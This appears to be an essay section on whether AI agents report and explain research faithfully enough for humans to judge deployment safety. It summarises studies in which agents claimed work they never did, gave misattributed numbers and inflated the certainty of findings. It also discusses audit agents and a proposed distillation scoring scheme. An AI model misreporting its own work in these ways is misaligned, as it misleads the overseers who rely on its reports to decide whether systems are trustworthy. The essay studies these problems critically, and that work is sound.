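Whether an AI system counts as "safe enough to deploy" depends on which dangers people tested for, which assumptions connect the tests to real use, and how much risk is acceptable. The people making that decision need to understand the evidence well enough to question it. They can't simply trust an agent's reading of the evidence if the agent is a copy or close relative of the system under review, because the evidence is supposed to help establish whether that system is trustworthy.

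People wouldn't need to read everything. Liu and colleagues leave judgements of significance, novelty and taste to human reviewers, and expect agents to turn the records into papers, slides or conversations on request. What people understand would then depend on how faithfully agents explain the records.

### How faithfully models explain research

Agents often misreport their own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents each write 15 papers on open scientific problems, pursuing research directions suggested by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

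Most of the bad numbers may be misattributed rather than invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. Such errors are easy to miss. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. In the same study, a second AI judge graded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as the original judge, so the failure rate of 114 in 135 depends heavily on who does the grading.

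Honest reports can still be hard to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments. But the reviewers gave the agents' papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even though the agents had already rewritten their "inscrutable" first versions. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The agents had responded to many critical reviews from AI tools by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the mini-papers in the August study.

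Models can do better when they explain other people's papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't invent or distort anything in 75 answers, but they left things out. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found that most leading models extracted data well but could struggle with scientific context. When agents had to find the literature themselves, they missed references or made them up.

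Summaries are harder to get right, because the writer has to choose what matters. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare summaries by humans with summaries by five models, without saying which was which. The documents came from science and several other fields. Depending on the model, readers ranked the human summary higher in 66–90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but thought those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read more smoothly. Someone who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore prefer the less faithful one.

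For safety evidence, the most worrying distortion may be a change in how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly small ones, to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. The models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5–64% of cases. Across rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. People do this too, and Belem and colleagues cite estimates that media reports inflate around 30% of scientific findings. The agent-readable records in *The Last Human-Written Paper* could add to the problem, because their format removes hedges to save space, and doubts are kept only if the author records them separately.

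Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, so the error rates may already be lower. Readers' overconfidence won't necessarily fall with them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts showing how a model reached its output, with or without a written explanation by a language model. With the explanation, they rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. These are self-reports, so they don't measure whether anyone understood better.

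### Agents as distillers

Agents could reduce research debt as well as add to it, since they have time to explain work that people neglect. They can also answer questions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system for scientific research with "audit agents" that scientists asked to explain a project's strategy, find the code behind a particular step and reproduce results. The team also used them to detect prohibited downloads.

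Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious form of distillation, which they call "compactification". An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new pieces of work that capture what the field had learned. A second agent would read only the new pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with more accurate predictions earning a higher score. Reviewers would have far less to read and fewer correlated papers to combine.

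The proposal is untested, but it includes a way to measure whether an explanation works, which alignment's earlier distillation projects lacked. The measure has two weaknesses. A faithful digest reproduces the errors of the papers it condenses, and an agent may predict those papers' conclusions from a text that no person can follow. Developers could address the second weakness by scoring each digest partly on how well a human safety reviewer who has read it predicts results they haven't seen.
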